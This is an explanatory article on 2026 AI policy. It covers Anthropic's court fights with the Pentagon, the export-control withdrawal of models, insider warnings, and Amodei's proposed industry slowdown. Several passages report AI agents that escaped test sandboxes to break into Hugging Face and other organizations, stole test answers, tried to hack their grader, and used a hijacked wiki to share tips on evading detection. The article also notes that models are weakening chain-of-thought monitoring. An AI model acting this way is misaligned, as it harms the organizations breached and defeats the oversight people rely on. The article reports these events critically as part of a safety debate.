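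### The lawsuits

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Congress requires all challenges under the 2018 law to be filed in the D.C. Circuit. In both, it argued that the government was punishing it for its speech, had given it no chance to respond, and had misapplied a law against sabotage to a contract dispute. The government replied that it had excluded a supplier it could not trust, and that courts should defer to it on national security.

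The first rulings were split. On March 26 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction suspending Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under section 3252. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The rulings let civilian agencies resume using Claude while the Pentagon continued to remove it.

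Meanwhile, the government was becoming keen on Anthropic's next model, Mythos. On April 7 the company announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and ten days later Amodei talked with senior White House officials about collaborating. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of Hegseth's department, was already using the model.

At a hearing on July 30, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Many AI safety researchers would agree with that description, but it applies equally to every frontier model, including those the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's competitors. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this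 respect than the others.

Lin, whom Biden appointed, ruled for Anthropic on August 27. By then the government had stopped defending Michael's main fear. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The government did not rebut this. Lin concluded that the government's remaining objection was a lack of "trust" that rested largely on Anthropic's public criticism. She found that Trump and Hegseth had retaliated against protected speech, that Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Hegseth had also skipped required steps, and the record did not show that he had considered a milder measure. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had violated the separation of powers.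 Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote it and Judge Neomi Rao joined; both are Trump appointees. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, but held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so as to deny its function. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot touch installed models, but the judges replied that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behavior of each one when it trains it.

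Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean something deceptive and subversive because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". In her view, it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing terms that the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

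Her warning is the best objection to the ruling. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so if good intentions are irrelevant, a secretary could find a supply-chain risk in any of them. The majority can reply that a soldier whose software stops working is in the same danger whatever the supplier's motive, and that Congress wrote "any person" rather than "an adversary". That is true of both accidents and betrayals, but a restriction that Anthropic stated openly in its contract is not a hidden danger, and the Pentagon could avoid it by not signing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

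The courts also disagreed about process. Lin thought a hearing before the designation would have mattered, because Anthropic could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistakes about how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the need for speed justified acting first. It also held that even if the 2018 law required earlier notice, the error did no harm, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned the company down on June 3.

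They disagreed most sharply about free speech. Lin relied on what the officials had written, including Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "Silicon Valley ideology", his line about effective altruism, and Michael's list of reasons for distrusting the company, which included its public statements. Katsas and Rao agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential.

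The order of events gives the majority some support. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and kept its security clearance throughout, and the ultimatum of February 24 was about the contract term. However, the refusal of that term explains only why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, not why Trump banned Claude from agencies with no military role or why Hegseth told every military supplier to shun the company. Retaliation is the most convincing explanation for those two measures, which were before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit.

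On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The designation under the 2018 law stays in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

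### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

While these cases were in progress, Trump issued an executive order in June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it does not impose a licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its two most advanced models. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, but they can also deprive Americans of a model sold over the internet, because its customers are everywhere. The government's worry about the models' cybersecurity guardrails had some basis. Anthropic had shown similar caution in April, when it briefed officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company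 and presented it as a tool for cyber defense. Lutnick partially cleared Mythos in June, and both models were available again on July 1.

In October, an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Companies now know that if they skip the voluntary review, the Commerce Department may pull their product from the market afterward, so they have a strong reason to get the government's approval first. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The main argument against calling this licensing is that companies may still legally release a model without asking, but that freedom is of little use to a company that would lose its best products for weeks if officials objected.

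In some ways the arrangement is worse than formal licensing, which normally comes with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat companies alike. A small company without contacts in Washington would find such a system harder to deal with than Anthropic or OpenAI would, the kind of disadvantage Sacks warned about in 2025.

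The withdrawal may also be what Trump meant on September 14, when he boasted that his administration had stopped AI "people" from doing bad "things". He did not elaborate (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

Less than two weeks earlier, in early September, the administration had sounded friendlier. Lutnick, whose department had forced the withdrawal, said Anthropic was "back on the right side". That was plausible as a comment on Mythos, since Anthropic had worked with the government on the model and had it back on the market. But Hegseth's lawyers were still defending his designation in the D.C. Circuit, and there is no sign that Anthropic had changed its mind about mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

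## Warnings from inside the AI companies, July to 11 September 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only that Washington back international work on the technology and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is AI research done by AI systems. The signatories worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, each generation perhaps faster than the last, until people can no longer understand or control the result.

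The workers wanted the means to slow down later, with a third party to check that every company did so, but they were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total kept rising, to about 1,400 by September. A calculation quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, set the early signatures against staff numbers on LinkedIn and came to 9.8% of Anthropic, 3.3% of OpenAI and 1.9% of Google DeepMind. These are small minorities, though the letter had been out for only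 a day, and they included some of the most senior people in the industry. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Nate Soares of the safety organization MIRI complained that the signatories were "softpedaling". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commute. thezvi thought the letter was deliberately vague, and rightly so, because this let people sign who agreed on the need to prepare but not on how bad things were. Hundreds of people signed, but a reader could easily have missed how frightened some of them were. Jacob Coxon, one of the 533 signatories from Anthropic,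 said six weeks later what the letter had left out.

### AI agents that escaped their tests

A week before the letter, on July 21, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

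Anthropic made a similar announcement about a week later. Its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to get test answers, not power, and people stopped them, so the incident is weak evidence that AI will kill everyone. It is much better evidence for a narrower worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out this worry on September 6 in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but did other things that plainly violated the spirit of their training (Pachocki, 2026). They had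 learned a particular rule and failed to extend the principle behind it to a new situation. Developers cannot write a rule for every situation, so they need models that extend the principles behind the rules they learn.

Pachocki also explained why such failures are getting harder to catch. OpenAI looks for them mainly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI avoids training the model on how that reasoning looks, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But newer models reason better without writing anything down and are better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI's evaluations indicated that the method was becoming less reliable. Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

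He thought the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was that the world would need them to defend against dangerous ones. He also admitted that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

The companies' conduct over the summer was just as divided. On August 18 OpenAI said it was pausing some model work because its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, and on September 3 it released Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable,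 verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and almost unknown. He had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. He had spent three years helping to make AI more capable, though he is often described as a safety researcher. His field was pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.

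He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday, September 8, after giving the story to the *Wall Street Journal*. In his telling, AI developers "earnestly believe" that their own technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt" and that senior people expressed more fear in private than in the press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him on both of his employers. He said that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed any other winner would be less responsible.

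Coxon thought that private companies should not make such a decision. He wrote that entering the final stage of the race was "a hubristic gamble" that should not begin on "a private company's Slack". According to The Washington Times (2026), he believed the summer's incidents had made pacing agreements among American labs more viable, but he thought the United States was not on track to prevent a global race. He asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

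He was more measured in an interview with Axios the next day, saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He was afraid of what would come, since "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that his colleagues were sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used that to justify pressing on. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation there. He still held shares in OpenAI, which could benefit from damage to Anthropic, but he had attacked both companies, and a slowdown would probably cost OpenAI's shareholders money too.

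The posts had more than 100 million views by the next day and more than 150 million by September 10, though X can count the same person more than once. Coxon gave interviews to *Wired* and *Time*, Wikipedia had an article about him within a day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

### The colleagues who agreed with him

Several people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon had written, which made it harder for the company to dismiss as a departing employee's complaints. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the probability above 10% over the next ten years. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem. Samuel Marks, another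 research lead, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Hubinger's estimate was less unusual than it sounded. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But the survey questions gave no time frame, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so he was considerably more worried than the typical researcher had been four years earlier.

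Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, also wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" AI agents that might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its foundation's board on September 9, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment. He wrote that most people could then die, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

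Kahn counts Google DeepMind staff among those who gave warnings that week. Some had already done so in July. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety there, wrote beside his signature on the letter that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". Another DeepMind safety researcher, Alex Turner, also resigned in July, but over Google's contract with the Pentagon. The contract allowed any lawful use of Google's Gemini models, without limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Anthropic had refused to give up those two limits.

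### Why people listened this time

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, several by people far better known than Coxon.

| Who | When | Views on X | What the public made of AI at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, leaving Google | May 2023 | No figure reported | Astonishment at ChatGPT, then five months old |
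| Jan Leike, leaving OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Interest in Altman's dismissal and return, as a boardroom drama |
| Mrinank Sharma, leaving Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | Opinion just turning against data centers |
| Jacob Coxon, leaving Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 150 million in two days | Anger about data centers, fear for jobs, news of escaped agents |

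Coxon thought the strong political response was "a question of timing" and pointed to the escapes, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Kahn agrees, as does Forlini (2026), who wrote in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the Hugging Face incident gave the public a tangible example of AI doing what would be a crime if a person did it. Timing must be part of the explanation, but the July letter, which Amodei signed, came only a week after OpenAI's disclosure and drew a much weaker political response.

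Coxon's wording and a senior scientist's confirmation seem to account for much of the difference. The letter's signatories wrote about pacing and oversight, while Coxon wrote about everyone being dead by 2030, and a senior scientist at the company he had just left then publicly agreed with him. Inside a lab, people can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Axios compared the effect on outsiders to hearing Boeing's head of safety say, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

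Kahn also suggests that using AI agents had made it easier for people to imagine losing control of AI. That is plausible, because the chatbots of 2023 only answered questions, whereas agents act on their users' behalf, and users can see them go wrong. But he offers no evidence, and this would explain a gradual change in opinion better than a sudden one.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centers. Opposition to them became a majority view in February and March 2026, and local resistance blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first quarter. Higher electricity bills don't make people fear extinction, but people who resent them may well be readier to believe the worst of the companies responsible. Politicians who were already looking for a position on AI therefore had a reason to respond quickly. Within about 48 hours, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had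 called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was preparing a bill to pause AI development.

Anthropic was among the AI companies preparing to list on the stock market. It had filed confidentially in June, was reportedly aiming for a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and would have to describe the risks of its business to investors. Coxon's resignation therefore had financial as well as scientific significance. People who distrusted the warning could also point to the listing as an obvious motive for it.

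The size of the reaction may have no deep cause. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and they keep hearing it because others find it plausible. A cascade can start by chance, for instance if a few prominent accounts share a post early. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon is no more likely to be right than Leike just because his audience was 25 times the size.

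### Hype, vagueness and doubt

People who dismissed the warnings most often called them advertising. They argued that saying a product might end the world implies it is very powerful, and that frightening politicians is a step toward regulatory capture. Many people took Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's listing, while others thought it was a communications disaster.

This is a weak account of the individuals. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested in two months. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July letter, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that people looked for ulterior motives partly because the alternative was disturbing. O'Callahan is vouching for his friends, but it is also hard to see how a company's shares become easier to sell when its own alignment lead admits that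 it has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build.

The companies deserve more suspicion. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the suspension to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) noted that hardly anyone expected that condition to be met soon, so Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of asking for one thing in public and paying lobbyists to seek the opposite. His example, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can sincerely fear the race and still lobby to stay ahead in it, but one that thinks the danger is extreme should be able to accept a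 requirement as modest as an audit.

Other critics accepted that Coxon was sincere but complained that he had given them nothing to act on. Forlini wanted documents, names and proposals. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that the result would be "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that the label "whistleblower", which several outlets used, did not fit because Coxon had revealed no secret information or specific wrongdoing.

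Much of this is right. Axios thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but conceded that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise" from outside. But Coxon's complaint was that sensible people who follow the rules may still build something they cannot control, because each fears that a competitor will get there first. He was not claiming that his managers had broken their own rules, and leaked emails would not settle whether his complaint is true. He did propose pacing agreements among American labs, although he left the details to others.

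Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and longtime critic of the industry, doubted the central claim. He considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. People who worry about superintelligence usually reply that nobody can predict the methods of something much cleverer than they are. That is reasonable, but it makes their fear very hard to test, and that week's posts did little to make it easier.

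The administration's first reactions were dismissive too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on the day Coxon resigned that America could not pause because China would not. On September 10 Emil Michael told a defense conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop", and described Coxon's message as a collection of existing fears in "one well-written tweet". David Sacks demanded that Anthropic's listing wait until someone had investigated the "whistleblower". He had accused the company of fear-mongering eleven months earlier, and if he still believed that, he was in effect challenging it to back up its warnings.

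### Altman's interview of September 11

In an interview on Friday, September 11, Sam Altman told Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*, that OpenAI favored a coordinated, industry-wide slowdown with its rivals, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. He said he would have no problem telling investors, if necessary, that OpenAI had put safety first at their expense. He added that investors had known of this possibility when they invested.

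Altman also ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, attributed this to safety concerns, but Kahn reported that Altman had hinted at another reason, that OpenAI's business was not yet ready. Two days before the interview, Nolan had written that the listing was slipping toward 2027. The delay is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was sacrificing anything for safety. Altman's support for a joint slowdown was more significant because it removed a common excuse for racing, that the other leading lab would never agree. He hinted that the companies had begun talks and might announce something soon. Amodei published his own plan the next day.

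## Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, four days after Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the company's head, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models.

Amodei called for a slowdown in which labs would keep training models and making technical progress, but would take long enough over each model to align it and add safeguards. Outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He expected progress to still seem fast. He also repeated his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so even on his own view a slowdown could delay those cures.

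### The two developments that changed his mind

Amodei thinks the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act as coherent agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments in 2026 persuaded him that it was time for a slowdown.

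One reason Amodei gives is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. His evidence is the labs' own writing, including Pachocki's essay of September 6 and Anthropic's account. The labs are in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot measure how much an unreleased model speeds up its developer's research, so readers must take much of this on trust.

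The other is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

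Amodei also argues that the problem extends beyond one company, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier case that OpenAI had not disclosed, in which its agents hijacked a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it as a message board to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection. Researchers discovered this later, which is a fair argument for having outside evaluators in the labs.

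The botnet forecast is a guess. It assumes that misalignment will stay about as bad as models become more capable, though developers will try to fix the failures they have seen. Even if Amodei is wrong about the date, he has a good case for pacing as long as capabilities are growing faster than the methods for controlling them. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's main monitoring method was becoming less reliable is better evidence for that than any forecast.

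### Why Amodei thinks safety research needs more time

Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a substantial part of its effort to safety research, but that this is no longer enough because risk prevention has to "keep up" with capabilities. More money and staff would not speed up some of this research much, because researchers need capable models to experiment on, and in his view those have only just arrived. He calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

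If researchers need two years to learn how to prevent a certain kind of failure, and the labs will reach a dangerous level of capability in one, doubling the safety budget may not let the researchers finish in time. Halving the rate of capability growth would give them the two years. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, if the labs spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He adds that the public would have more time to decide how it wants the technology used.

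One objection to a slowdown is that AI able to speed up capabilities research can also speed up safety research, so the two might keep pace without one. This is a reason for hope, but it depends on labs assigning their best models to safety work, and a lab in a close race has a strong reason to use them to build the next model instead.

### The three steps

Amodei's plan has one step that a company can take alone, one that needs cooperation from its competitors and one that needs cooperation from governments. He attached no penalty to any of them when he set them out.

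| Step | What it would limit | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | A lab's control over what outsiders learn about its safety | Outside teams, such as METR | The evaluators could report it and publish their findings |
| Coordination among companies in democratic countries | Unsafe practices and "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | The same evaluators | Exposure, and any penalty that governments chose to add |
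| Coordination with authoritarian governments | At first, uses of AI that every government fears | Not settled | Probably the end of the agreement |

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access like that of employees. They get offices, badges and company laptops, according to Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. They would verify that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei named the nonprofit METR as one possible evaluator. Anthropic committed to the arrangement at once and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. Nolan reported that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

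Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Embedding evaluators does not slow AI development by itself, but it matters to a slowdown because a lab is unlikely to hold back for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back too.

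The slowdown itself would come from coordination among frontier labs in democratic countries. They would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, a word that suggests a lab whose safety work kept up could move faster. Amodei did not say in September how much labs should slow down, so people could agree with the plan while imagining very different speeds. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) found numbers only in Amodei's sequel, which came eleven weeks later.

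In the last step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. According to Nolan, Amodei would start with goals that all governments share, such as outlawing the use of AI to create biological weapons. This is a sensible first step politically, since no government wants terrorists to have such weapons, but it is much less promising as practice for verification. The 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years. The ban also wouldn't slow AI development in general, so governments would still have to reach an agreement on speed. Amodei acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify and promised only to try, "to the extent this is possible".

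### What was new since June

In June 2026 Amodei had proposed much less drastic measures. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

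This already went further than Anthropic's position in 2025, when it mainly wanted companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei also wrote in June that powerful AI might "perhaps relatively soon" resemble nuclear material more than an airplane, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. But he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves", and Anthropic offered that month to join a worldwide suspension only under certain conditions.

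Because of the summer's events, by September Amodei wanted to act on the development of AI models as well as their release. Testing before release protects customers and the public from dangerous products, but it does little about what happens in the laboratory beforehand. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had not released, so an FAA for AI that inspected only finished products might not have seen it before the attack. Recursive self-improvement is a similar problem, because a lab can use a model to build its successor without selling either.

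The June plan was stronger in one respect, because it gave the government the power to stop a company, whereas the September plan began with a company's voluntary promise. The two plans fit together reasonably well, since officials deciding whether to block a model would learn a lot from evaluators who had watched its training. But many people read the September essay on its own, and some of them understandably took it for a proposal that the industry should police itself.

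### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs responded by endorsing a slower pace, all within nine hours that Saturday.

Altman's endorsement was the most specific. He replied on X that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. He accepted the first of Amodei's steps and the general aim of the others, but no particular limit on OpenAI's progress. A few days earlier, OpenAI had published a long statement in favor of mandatory national safety requirements.

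Hassabis supported the call and Musk signaled agreement, but four days later Huamani named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to embedded evaluators. Musk's support was more surprising, because his company had been absent from the July letter. It was unclear how far any of the companies would go in imposing new limits or safety checks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). None of the endorsements settled who would slow down first, by how much or for how long.

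### The antitrust question

Amodei wrote that coordination would be easier if the government mediated, and that the labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

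On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, citing this sequence of statements as evidence. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The customers supposedly harmed are paying subscribers, as *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) explains. They would get a worse chatbot for their money if its maker and all its rivals had agreed to slow improvements.

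The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as proof of intent.

The public evidence that a slowdown pact already existed looks weak. Competitors do not form an agreement by separately saying that slower development would be better, and no company had specified a pace. Lehane's remark lends the claim more support, but labs can work together for weeks on how to test models without deciding how quickly to improve them.

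A real pact would carry much greater legal risk, even if its members were sincere. The plaintiffs do not need to allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they have not done so. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court answered that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to explain why their case is different. Amodei's request for a waiver was therefore prudent, although the plaintiffs used it against him.

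AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's narrow exemption. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were trying to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), though critics of the administration, also called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed a structure for safety talks that wouldn't need an exemption.

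It would be simpler for Congress to set the limits, because each lab would only have to obey the law rather than agree with the others on speed. A statute would also bind companies that prefer not to join a pact.

### Karpf's objection

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, thought the comparison left out the most important part. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that banks have supervisors because the government requires them, and cooperate because they fear enormous fines. He argued that this sort of monitoring does not work without legal requirements and the threat of fines.

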